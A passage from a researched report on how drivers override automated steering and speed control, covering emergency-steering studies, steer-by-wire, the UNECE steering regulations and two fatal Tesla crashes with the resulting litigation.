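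| Simulator, 100 km/h | Decoupled until the driver steers back by more than 22 degrees | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The first study used a strong motor because weaker ones had little effect in earlier tests when drivers were holding the wheel. The extra torque made the system harder for drivers to stop, but it still failed more often than it succeeded, and many drivers could not control the steering during the false alarm.

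The tugs pointed in the direction of the coming manoeuvre, and they helped more than the beep when the alarm was false. But they may not solve the problem. In a study of steering cues that Schneider reviews, a cue that came before drivers would have reacted on their own delayed their steering, because they corrected the tug first.

On the test track, the drivers thought they were trying out a new steering system. When the obstacle appeared and the torque came on, the coupled cars moved 45 centimetres sideways, 9 centimetres more than the cars without any help but far too little to avoid the obstacle. The false intervention moved them 17 centimetres, which all 15 drivers controlled easily. This version's false interventions were safe mainly because it had so little effect on the car.

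The decoupled version ignored the driver's steering for half a second. The driver could then take back control by turning against the manoeuvre, and full control returned at 0.8 seconds regardless. This version moved the cars 1.31 metres around the obstacle. In the false alarm it moved them 1.82 metres, and no driver stayed within the limit, even though the researchers had lowered the speed to 30 km/h for safety.

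In the third study, Hesse and colleagues tried letting drivers regain control by steering against the manoeuvre. They set the threshold at 22 degrees because drivers on the test track had steered back by less than that against correct manoeuvres and by more against false ones. Every driver who experienced the false alarm passed the threshold, but on average only after 0.67 to 0.71 seconds, when the car already had too much sideways speed to stay in its lane.

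All these results depend heavily on how far the car has to move sideways. Schneider describes a test by Sieber and colleagues in which nobody hit the obstacle, with or without automatic steering. The car had to move only 0.6 metres sideways in that test, compared with 1.2 to 1.85 metres in the DLR's work. Drivers seem more willing to swerve when a small swerve is enough.

### Why a false swerve is so hard to stop

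The two errors in emergency steering are that the system is right and the driver blocks it, or that it is wrong and the driver cannot stop it. A simple calculation shows why fixing one tends to worsen the other. Suppose a false intervention accelerates the car sideways at $a$ for a time $t$, and the driver then steers back just as hard. The car travels $\frac{1}{2}at^2$ before the driver acts and the same distance again while its sideways motion dies away:

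$$y = at^2$$

With $a$ at 4 metres per second squared, a driver who takes 0.7 seconds to react ends up 1.96 metres to one side, close to the 1.7 to 2 metres in the DLR's third study. Staying within 0.85 metres would require a reaction in 0.46 seconds. At the same acceleration, the system needs 0.96 seconds to move the car 1.85 metres around a real obstacle. An intervention gentle enough for a surprised driver to stop would have to start earlier, when the system has had less time to confirm the danger. When automatic braking is triggered falsely, the car at least stays in its lane.

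The best setting depends on the ratio of correct to false interventions. If the Michigan collision rates are accurate and there are $n$ correct interventions for every false one, the expected number of collisions per false intervention is $0.227n + 0.375$ with the soft setting, $0.047n + 0.875$ with the stiff one and 1 with the decoupled wheel. The soft setting does best when $n$ is below about 2.8, and decoupling does best above that. The stiff setting is never the best of the three at these rates, but groups of eight are too small to rule it out.

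A ratio of 2.8 is harder to beat than it sounds because true emergencies are rare. If a driver needed such a swerve once in 500,000 kilometres, decoupling would prevent more collisions than it caused only if false swerves happened less than once in 1.4 million kilometres. The requirement is less strict if most false swerves happen on an empty road. In the simulator, every false swerve met oncoming traffic. If only one in ten did, the limit would be one false swerve in 140,000 kilometres. On the other hand, counting collisions treats a crash that the system failed to prevent as equal to one that it caused, which few manufacturers or courts would do.

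Hesse and colleagues concluded that no design they knew of gave both a large benefit and reliable control over false alarms. They doubted that a driver could control a false swerve in such situations at all. If they are right, safety depends almost entirely on the system's sensors, because the driver cannot serve as a backup. United Nations rules also set legal conditions for decoupling the driver from the steering.

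### Steer-by-wire

The test-track car could steer regardless of the driver's input because it had steer-by-wire. This system replaces the steering column with sensors that read the steering wheel's angle, a computer that calculates how far to turn the road wheels, and a motor that turns them. The driver and the automation therefore no longer push against each other. The computer must still select one of their commands or combine them, and the engineers who write its rules also decide how much of the result the driver feels.

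Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues (2014), in *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation*, tested what happens when the driver's and the system's steering commands are added together. Thirty people driving at 50 km/h in a simulator had to swerve around an area marked off with pylons without leaving a road 6 metres wide. The system predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead. If that position was off the road, one version applied a torque to the steering wheel to advise the driver, and another corrected the angle of the road wheels directly.

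The advisory torque changed the forces on the wheel but had no significant effect on how far drivers turned it or where the car went. It was very weak, at 0.5 N·m per radian, a twelfth of the soft setting in the Michigan experiment. Direct correction kept the cars on the road, but it led drivers to steer unintentionally, and cars hit pylons.

The likely reason is that the drivers could no longer feel through the steering wheel what the car was doing. Suppose a driver steers for 5 degrees of left turn at the road wheels and the system subtracts 3. The car turns by 2 degrees, but the driver can't feel the correction and naturally turns further. The researchers also tested a version with both the correction and a torque, which shows that decoupled steering can still give the driver some feel for the manoeuvre. In the Michigan experiment, drivers with a decoupled wheel that moved with the automation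 took no longer than the others to press the button and take over again.

Askew's *What is steer-by-wire and is it safe?* (April 2026) lists Mercedes, Tesla, Lexus and Nio as the leading makes with steer-by-wire. Tesla uses it in the Cybertruck and Nio in the ET9. Mercedes offers it as an option on the updated EQS, the first production car from a German maker to have it, according to Electric Cars Report's *Mercedes-Benz EQS Introduces Steer-by-Wire Technology* (2026). A conventional steering column is still standard on the EQS, Wheelfront reports. Infiniti sold a version about a decade earlier that kept a mechanical linkage as a backup, while Mercedes relies on a second set of electronics.

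These makers mostly advertise easier parking and less arm movement. The EQS wheel turns 170 degrees from end to end, according to Autocar's *Driven*. This short travel also affects override rules, because the DLR's limit of 22 degrees is about a quarter of the EQS wheel's travel to one side, but 4 per cent of the travel on a conventional wheel that makes one and a half turns each way. Engineers therefore cannot simply apply a threshold in degrees from one kind of car to the other, especially if the steering ratio also changes with speed.

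Drivers may need time to learn to interpret the feedback from such a wheel, which is a problem if an emergency happens before they have. Auto Express reports criticism that steer-by-wire systems feel inconsistent as speed and conditions change, and TechRadar's *Mercedes' new steer-by-wire tech is the next big EV trend* describes the EQS system as hard to get used to at first.

Steering disengages FSD in Tesla's Cybertruck, as it does in Teslas with a steering column. There appears to be no public account of how Mercedes, Lexus or Nio prioritise the driver's steering against an evasive manoeuvre in their steer-by-wire cars. According to Wheelfront, which draws on a MotorTrend comparison, the Mercedes and Nio systems force the car to stop fairly soon after detecting a fault, while Tesla's warns the driver and allows the journey to continue with reduced functions.

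### Adding to steering that the driver has begun

Another design avoids most of the conflict by acting only after the driver starts to swerve. Zhang and Wang describe this function, from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, in *Path Planning and Motion Control in Evasive Steering Assist*. If the driver does not turn the wheel hard enough, the motor adds force in the same direction. The developers tested it in vehicles, using as the obstacle a balloon car of the type in Euro NCAP's tests.

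Drivers can defeat an automatic swerve by resisting it. They have much less to correct if the system adds torque only after they start to swerve, because their arms are already moving that way. This approach should also cause fewer false alarms, because a sensor error on a clear road has no effect unless the driver happens to swerve at the same moment. The driver can still choose badly, for example by turning towards a cyclist, so the system should check that the chosen side is free before adding torque.

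Schneider reviews two tests of this approach. Gußner and colleagues used a real car and a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, and Itoh and colleagues used a simulator. In both tests, drivers had fewer collisions with the support than without it. But some of Itoh's participants took no avoiding action, so the system never started, and Itoh and colleagues concluded that fully automatic steering might be necessary for such drivers. An assist of this kind would also have had no steering to add to on the DLR's test track, where the 15 drivers without automatic steering tried to brake but did not steer.

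## United Nations rules on who has priority in steering

Before a carmaker can sell a car with automatic steering in Europe, it must show an approval authority that the driver can overpower the system. This requirement comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical regulations under a 1958 treaty. When one country approves a type of car under a regulation, the other countries that apply that regulation accept the approval.

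Countries join each UN regulation separately, and many of the members are outside Europe. *UN Regulation No. 79*, a page on the vehicle rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists 52 parties to the steering regulation. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 for the regulation on automated lane keeping. Australia first wrote the steering rules into its own law. Under the Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities' *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), the UN rules counted as equivalent to the national standard. Australia has applied the UN regulation itself since February 2025.

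The United States has not joined the 1958 treaty because no US authority approves cars before they go on sale. It therefore has no approvals to exchange, and its law does not provide for accepting those of other governments. Manufacturers instead certify their own cars against federal standards, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards and can order recalls. The United States does belong to a parallel 1998 treaty, which harmonises technical requirements without mutual recognition of approvals.

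Three regulations determine who has priority at the steering wheel. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment, including lane keeping and emergency steering. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. The driver need not supervise while this system is steering but must be available to take over.

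| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overrides the system | Deliberate action by the driver, at any time | A steering input by the driver | A steering input above a threshold of force and duration, which varies with the driver's attention |
| Force limit | 50 N | 50 N | No figure |
| What happens afterwards | Largely up to the manufacturer | The system may stay active if the driver has priority | The system switches off |
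| What the driver must be told | Whether lane keeping is active or on standby; any correction or emergency manoeuvre | Whether the system is active or on standby | That the system has switched off, by a visual signal and usually a sound |

### Fifty newtons at the rim

Regulation 79 applies the 50 N limit to brief corrections such as lane keeping assist, emergency steering, continuous lane keeping, and lane changes the driver commands with the indicator. Automatic parking at up to 10 km/h has no force limit, but the driver must be able to switch it off at any time.

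The limit is a force at the rim, while engineers and safety raters usually work with torque. The two are related by the radius $r$ of the wheel:

$$\tau = F \times r = 50 \times 0.19 = 9.5\ \text{N·m}$$

A driver holding a wheel 38 centimetres across may therefore have to apply 9.5 N·m of torque, which is like hanging about 5 kilograms from the rim. Euro NCAP gives full marks only up to 2.5 N·m, or about 13 N at the rim, which is just over a quarter of that effort.

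On a smaller wheel, the same 50 N produces less torque. For a non-round control, such as a yoke, Regulation 79 defines the radius as the distance from the centre to the point where the driver applies the effort. If there are several such points, the radius is measured to the one that needs the greatest effort.

Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces a test of the limit on the force needed to override lane keeping. The car follows a bend by itself, at 80 to 90 per cent of the sideways acceleration the manufacturer designed the system for. The driver then steers out of the lane, and the car passes if this takes less than 50 N. The manufacturer must document that the same holds across the system's whole operating range.

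The 50 N test is a good check of whether a driver who means to take over can do so. It does not check for accidental override, because it sets only a maximum force. If lane centering switched off at 5 N, the weight of a resting hand might be enough to cancel it, and the car would still pass. Regulation 79 refers to override by "deliberate action", which could imply that an accident should not count. But the test does not require the system to keep steering when someone leans on the wheel or knocks it with a knee.

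Lowering the maximum would not change that. Protection in both directions would also require a minimum, or a rule that the system resume by itself after an accidental override.

### The argument over "excessive intervention"

The principle is older than the number. A United Nations (2004) text already allowed the driver to override steering assistance by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. When a working group began writing detailed rules for automatic steering, it had to settle how much resistance was compatible with that. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver override of ACSF systems* (2016) records an April proposal to refine the wording on deliberate override. (ACSF stands for automatically commanded steering function, the regulation's term for continuous lane keeping and similar functions.)

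The group's draft required systems to suppress "excessive intervention", such as excessive steering torque, so that the driver could still steer and the car would not behave unexpectedly. In June 2016, the international manufacturers' organisation, OICA, objected to the lack of a measurable standard. Its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016) called for objective thresholds for the driver's ability to override safely.

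The manufacturers had a point, because two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the same pull on the wheel was excessive, and the treaty would require every country to accept the more lenient authority's approval. However, a force limit covers only one way steering can be excessive, since even a light pull can be dangerous if it comes suddenly or at the wrong moment.

The 2018 text of Regulation 79 keeps the phrase and adds numerical limits. Besides the 50 N force limit, lane keeping may not use a sideways acceleration above 3 metres per second squared, and the rate at which that acceleration changes, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. The last limit restricts abrupt movements, which the force limit alone would not.

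Discussion of the override force continued through 2017. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* (2017) lists a Korean paper from June on the effort needed to override emergency steering and lane changes. In August, OICA and the European parts suppliers' association, CLEPA, presented a bench study of a 50 N force. All the participants agreed that they could handle this force easily, and the two organisations concluded that it was appropriate for every category of steering function. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA submitted another paper on the maximum force in November.

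The bench study supports the limit for a driver who is awake, holding the wheel and expecting the force. It is much weaker evidence for the limit in emergency steering, where the force comes as a surprise. Most drivers in the German Aerospace Center's first simulator study could not control a false swerve, although the motor's strongest pull was only about 52 N on a 38-centimetre wheel. They were probably strong enough to turn the wheel but didn't do so in time.

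### What emergency steering may do

Regulators considered safety tests as well as the driver's strength. In September 2016, their working party on steering and brakes supported adding emergency steering to the regulation but noted that no objective tests of its safety existed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal of provisions for an Emergency Steering Function (ESF)*. The next year, Japan submitted papers on testing for false reactions, including one on where to place a plastic sheet on the test track.

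Under the 2018 text of Regulation 79, emergency steering may start only when the car detects a risk of collision, and it must not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It may not cross a lane marking except to bring the car back when it has drifted out of its lane or the driver has begun to change lanes. If one side has no marking, it may move the car at most 0.75 metres towards that side. The car must give the driver a visual signal and a sound or vibration by the time the manoeuvre begins.

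These limits make a false swerve less dangerous by keeping it small, but they also remove much of the possible benefit of emergency steering. A movement of 0.75 metres is just within what the German researchers counted as controlled, but it is too small to avoid the obstacles in their trials.

Decoupling the steering wheel is also hard to reconcile with Regulation 79, because the driver cannot override the system by applying force to a decoupled wheel. Steer-by-wire is legal, but the driver must still be able to override the automation through it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 13 to the 03 series of amendments* (2025) reports that the World Forum adopted clearer provisions for steer-by-wire in June 2025, with all 35 parties present voting in favour.

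### Level 2: the driver comes first

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024, six months after the United Nations (2024) sent the draft to the treaty's members for objections. It allows a Level 2 system to remain active while the driver overrides it, "provided that priority is given to the driver input". The driver can override the system's steering with a force of no more than 50 N, and the system may let the driver make small corrections, such as steering around a pothole.

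The regulation is more precise about the pedals than about what happens after the driver steers. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control must stay off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, speed control must resume afterwards. The regulation has no matching requirement for steering support to return or stay off. It therefore appears to let manufacturers choose whether lane centering stays on, pauses or switches off when the driver steers, which was the choice that mattered most in the Autosteer crashes. The designs of Ford, GM and Tesla could each comply.

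Other provisions reduce the danger of an unnoticed switch-off. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not pass automatically to any other system that continuously steers or controls its speed. A manufacturer that treated steering as a command to switch off the whole system therefore could not leave cruise control running, which Tesla did with Autosteer. But if the manufacturer treats the same movement as an override of steering alone, speed control can apparently continue.

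Regulation 171 also requires the car to show whether the system is active or on standby, with unambiguous and timely signals. The signals can be visual, audible or felt, as long as they suit the circumstances. The manufacturer must explain how to override the system in free, non-technical materials. These requirements are sensible, but some Tesla drivers left the road even though they had a chime, an icon and a manual.

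One provision comes close to addressing the problem in the Autosteer crashes. If a driver accelerates past the maximum speed at which the system may assist, the manufacturer must ensure that the car stays controllable, for example by not ending the steering support while the driver's hands are off the wheel. There is no such example for a driver who cancels the support by steering, presumably because that driver has at least one hand on the wheel. In the Autosteer crashes, a hand on the wheel did not mean that the driver was paying attention.

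### Automated lane keeping: guarding against accidents

Under Regulation 157, the driver may be doing something else, such as using the car's display. If an accidental bump of the wheel switched off the automated steering, nobody would be driving, so the override threshold must be "designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must combine a force with a duration and vary with factors including whether the driver is attentive, which the car judges from the driver's gaze or head movements.

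Regulation 157 sets no figures for steering override, so the manufacturer has to justify its own to the technical service that assesses the car. To use invented figures, a manufacturer might let a driver who is watching the road take over by applying 3 N·m of steering torque for a fifth of a second, but require 8 N·m for a full second from one who is looking down. A 4 N·m pull would then have no effect if the driver's arm slipped while reading, but would take over at once if the driver had looked up and seen debris.

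When the driver overrides the system by steering while holding the wheel, it normally switches off completely. It is not allowed to hand over to ordinary lane centering or cruise control, but it may reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver adjust. Emergency braking and other collision safeguards stay available. The car shows that the system is off and sounds a warning, unless it has just sounded one to ask the driver to take over.

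Regulation 157 allows the system to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. The car must record that it reduced or suppressed the driver's input, and record separately when steering switched the system off. An investigator would then at least know which control the driver had used.

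The rules for Level 2 and automated cars differ because the driver is responsible for driving in the first and the system in the second. A Level 2 driver has to step in when the system makes a mistake, so refusing a deliberate override could cause a crash, while an attentive driver can quickly correct an accidental one. In an automated car, the greater danger is that the system gives up control to someone who isn't ready.

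This reasoning works only if Level 2 drivers are attentive, and the 111 override crashes in NHTSA's investigation are evidence that some are not. The car could adjust its override threshold to the driver's attention, since Regulation 171 already requires it to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, and the threshold could vary widely below 50 N. A system could require 2.5 N·m from a driver who is watching the road and 5 N·m from one who has looked away for several seconds. But it could misjudge a driver who has turned to look at a cyclist and then needs to steer. Requiring the driver to hold the steering input for a minimum time would be harder to justify at Level 2, because even half a second's delay matters when the driver is correcting the system's error.

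### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the system starts

In the original Regulation 171, the paragraphs on hands-free driving, and most of those on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, were only headings marked "Reserved". Above 10 km/h, the car had to ask the driver to hold the wheel if the driver's hands had been off it for 5 seconds, or up to 10 seconds if the car could confirm that the driver was watching the road.

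Regulators soon began revising the text. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) went to the World Forum's March 2025 session, and a United Nations (2025) notice shows amendments going through the six-month procedure. By May 2026, a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) referred to the original version, a 01 series and a 02 series. Another paper for the same meeting would have changed the paragraph on steering support when the system reaches its limits.

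A proposal from April 2026 would allow cars to omit the hands-on request at speeds of up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It would also clarify when a system may start a manoeuvre. The proposal was under formal review for the May meeting.

Both changes affect override even if the 50 N limit stays the same. A driver with no hands on the wheel can't feel the system begin to turn it, and has to reach the wheel before applying any force. If the system chose the manoeuvre, the driver may also have had no reason to expect it. Even the original text therefore requires the system to give the driver enough notice to react to a manoeuvre it starts, with information at least 3 seconds ahead where possible.

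Advance notice of a lane change matters more than how much force the driver needs to override the steering. Regulation 171 limits the extra sideways acceleration during a lane change to 1.5 metres per second squared. A car that begins to move over at that rate travels $\frac{1}{2} \times 1.5 \times 1^2 = 0.75$ metres sideways in the first second. In the 3.6-metre lane of the earlier example, that takes it almost to the line before a driver who needs a second to grip the wheel has begun to steer. With 3 seconds' warning, the driver could have both hands on the wheel before the car moved, but a driver who misses the message doesn't gain that time, however light the steering is.

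These provisions matter more to Tesla's FSD (Supervised) than the force limit does, because FSD starts many manoeuvres by itself. It disengages when the driver steers, which fits the override rule if the driver needs no more than 50 N. It would be harder to approve a feature that then switched FSD back on because the car had classified the override as accidental, since the original Regulation 171 allows a system to go from off to on only when the driver deliberately switches it on. A manufacturer could argue that the system had only been on standby, but the driver's input would still need to have priority for as long as the override lasted.

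### The United States has no equivalent limit

No US federal safety standard appears to set a maximum override force for Level 2 steering or to specify what the system must do after the driver steers. The standard with the closest title, number 203, aims to reduce chest, neck and face injuries when the driver's body hits the steering wheel. NHTSA's test procedure for it describes an impact at 15 mph (24 km/h) in which the force on the column must not exceed 2,500 pounds (about 11,100 N), except for a few milliseconds.

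Federal standards cover some other assistance functions, including automatic emergency braking. For steering override, NHTSA relies mainly on its general power over safety defects, which it used against Autosteer. This power lets the agency act on a system that is too easy to switch off by accident, a problem the UN limit doesn't address. But the agency usually acts after crashes have happened, and it has to argue each case without a set force limit. Before a car goes on sale in Europe, an authority can reject it for needing 60 N to override, but a car that needs only 5 N passes the same test.

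## The Key Largo and Katy crashes: the accelerator pedal against the automation

In most Level 2 systems, pressing the accelerator overrides the automatic speed control until the driver lifts off. The driver was pressing it in two fatal Tesla crashes. George McGee held the pedal down lightly for about a minute in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. In Katy, Texas, in June 2026, a driver pressed it to the floor.

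### Sixty-six seconds on Card Sound Road

McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home from Boca Raton, a trip of about 100 miles (160 km) that he made two or three times a week. Near the end he took Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the drive based on the car's data and the testimony.

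Autopilot was on, and its cruise control, TACC, was limited to 45 mph (72 km/h) on this kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph (100 km/h). He never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent of the way, and both sides agree that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. After six seconds of such an override, the car shows a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car showed this message about 66 seconds before the crash and kept steering while he pressed the pedal.

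Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee was on the phone to an airline when he dropped it and reached down to pick it up. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, for no recorded reason. The Model S ran through the junction and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

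The last alert came too late to prevent the crash, even for a driver who was looking at the display. At 62 mph (100 km/h), a car covers about 46 metres in 1.65 seconds. A driver who took one second to react and then braked at 8 m/s² would still have hit the Tahoe at almost 80 km/h. McGee would have had much more time if he had been watching the road. He acknowledged that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds, away. His car could have stopped from that speed in about 50 metres.

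During the override, the car still steered itself, but McGee's foot set the speed and the cruise control would not brake. Inadvertent overrides of Autosteer had the reverse effect, turning off the automatic steering but leaving the cruise control on. In those crashes, the car at least drifted out of its lane, which a driver might notice. McGee's car stayed in its lane at 100 km/h and felt much as it had with the whole system working. Without automatic steering, he could hardly have searched the floor for long before the car began to wander.

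If he had lifted his foot, the cruise control would have resumed and slowed the car towards 45 mph. A car at 62 mph has almost twice the kinetic energy of one at 45, so a crash would have been less severe. The crash would probably still have happened, because Autopilot did not stop for stop signs in 2019.

### Was emergency braking disabled?

The parties agree about the speed, the pedal and the steering. They also agree that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph but neither activated. They disagree about whether accelerating past the TACC limit had temporarily disabled emergency braking and the rest of Autopilot's control over speed. The court treated this as a question of fact for the jury.

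Tesla gave two explanations for the lack of braking. One was that McGee was commanding the car to go with the accelerator pedal. Tesla (2025) also argued, in its motion to overturn the verdict, that emergency braking in 2019 was designed only for the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was side-on, off the road and in the dark. According to Tesla, the car detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not steer or brake.

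The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, gave some similar reasons for the failure to brake or warn, including the Tahoe's orientation, the lighting, the lack of lane information and the speed. He considered the failure a defect but never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. If these reasons are right, the car would probably not have braked for the Tahoe even with McGee's foot off the accelerator, so whether the pedal disabled emergency braking may matter less to the outcome than it first appears.

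The missing warning is harder to excuse. A chime takes no control away from the driver, so McGee's acceleration was no reason to withhold it. Tesla answered that drivers ignore a car that warns of too many things outside its lane, and that under NHTSA's tests at the time, cars were not supposed to give such warnings. That is a fair point about a single parked car at the roadside, but it is less persuasive when the Tesla has also detected that the road is about to end. Tesla would reply that this detection, too, was experimental.

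### Tesla's case and the plaintiffs'

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective design and for failing to warn. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he was driving the car himself because he was speeding, was holding the wheel and had "his foot on the accelerator". McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Tesla had tested leading 2019 cars and found that none could have avoided a collision at his speed.

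The plaintiffs did not dispute that McGee was at fault, but argued that Tesla shared the blame, partly because it let him use Autopilot on that road. Tesla's owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but he could still switch it on there. The 45 mph limit strengthens this argument, because the car could apply it only by detecting that it was not on a highway. The car could presumably have used the same information to block Autosteer.

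Tesla replied that under the SAE standard, the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system. It argued that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6, which was designed for hands-free driving, restricted the system to certain roads. Disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, but he would have had to steer and might have looked up sooner. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have crashed while distracted in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign.

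The evidence on driver monitoring was stronger. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive after repeated warnings about inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Moore put the average reset time at two and a half minutes. On the final drive, McGee had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

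Moore argued that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash because McGee would have either been suspended or behaved better to avoid it. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody can know whether Autopilot would have been available that day. The judge found this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh, and remarked that Tesla had since adopted such a suspension. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behavior came partly from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which are weak evidence.

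In the last 20 seconds, the car continuously detected McGee's hands on the wheel. For Tesla, this showed that he was in control. It also supports the plaintiffs' objection to measuring attention by steering torque, because he looked at the floor at some point during those seconds. Pressing the accelerator shows that the driver wants more speed, but it is also a weak measure of attention, because a driver can keep a foot on the pedal without watching the road.

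The plaintiffs' last main argument concerned what drivers expected. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, although he knew it would not stop for signs. The plaintiffs cited Elon Musk's 2016 statement that emergency braking probably worked better with Autopilot on, because the computer then knows the car's path and can brake earlier. There is no evidence that McGee had heard this, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. Under Florida law, though, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that another car would have done better.

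The argument that McGee overrode the system explains why the car was going 62 mph instead of 45. The stronger part of the plaintiffs' case was that a driver with his record could still use automatic steering on that road, which the override argument does not explain.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. The compensation figures are Tesla's share of larger sums. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

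The jury heard several theories of what was wrong with the car, so its verdict against Tesla does not settle whether the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla settled several other cases after the trial and retired the name "Autopilot", according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash*.

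Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups supported the appeal in July because they feared the verdict could stifle innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). In September, the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car.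 No decision had been reported by early December.

### The crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, at about 8 p.m. and in daylight, a 2025 Model 3 was travelling east on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street in Katy with a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). The street ends at a junction where through traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on, left the road and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76.

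The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary information on 15 July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), data recovered from the car show that the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

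The driver, Michael Butler, was delivering food. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that he told investigators he had "passed out" and that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with FSD on. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) describes an affidavit in which he also recalled changing the music on the touchscreen. He denied having felt ill. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs.

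According to court documents reported by ABC7 Chicago, the car rolled through a stop sign in the final seconds before the crash. It was supposed to turn left, but the steering wheel turned right as the accelerator went down. Within six seconds, the pedal was fully pressed and the car was doing 73 mph (117 km/h). Butler did not brake or try to turn away. Investigators found no mechanical fault. They learned that he had used FSD without trouble on earlier deliveries that day, and they found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July.

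The reported speed is plausible with the accelerator fully pressed. If the car was moving at 16 km/h when the pedal went down, it would have needed to accelerate at about 4.7 m/s² to reach 117 km/h in six seconds. That is hard acceleration, but an ordinary electric car can achieve it. The car would have covered about 110 metres in that time.

Several explanations fit some of this evidence. Butler may have meant to hurry a system he found too cautious, as the phone searches suggest, but a driver doing so would normally lift off or brake before reaching a house. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake and pressed harder when the car failed to slow. Or he may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. The tests make some medical causes less likely, but a person can faint and test normal afterwards. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver still had the accelerator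 pressed after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). This fits a pedal mistake or a loss of consciousness better than deliberate acceleration.

Avila's family has sued Butler and Tesla. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Tesla sued after Katy crash leaves 76-year-old woman dead*, they allege that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or suffered "sudden unintended acceleration". The pedal data, if accurate, count against the second claim, though vehicle logs have limits. The first claim is still open, because a car can fail to respond to a house in its path even when the driver is pressing the accelerator.

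Fortune went further than the NTSB when it ran an Associated Press report, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026), under a headline stating that investigators had found that a human was steering. The NTSB's preliminary page covers the accelerator but does not identify who or what was steering. Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla can leave the automatic steering on, as it did in Key Largo. If FSD was still steering in Katy, it failed to take a turn, though the car may have been going too fast to make it.

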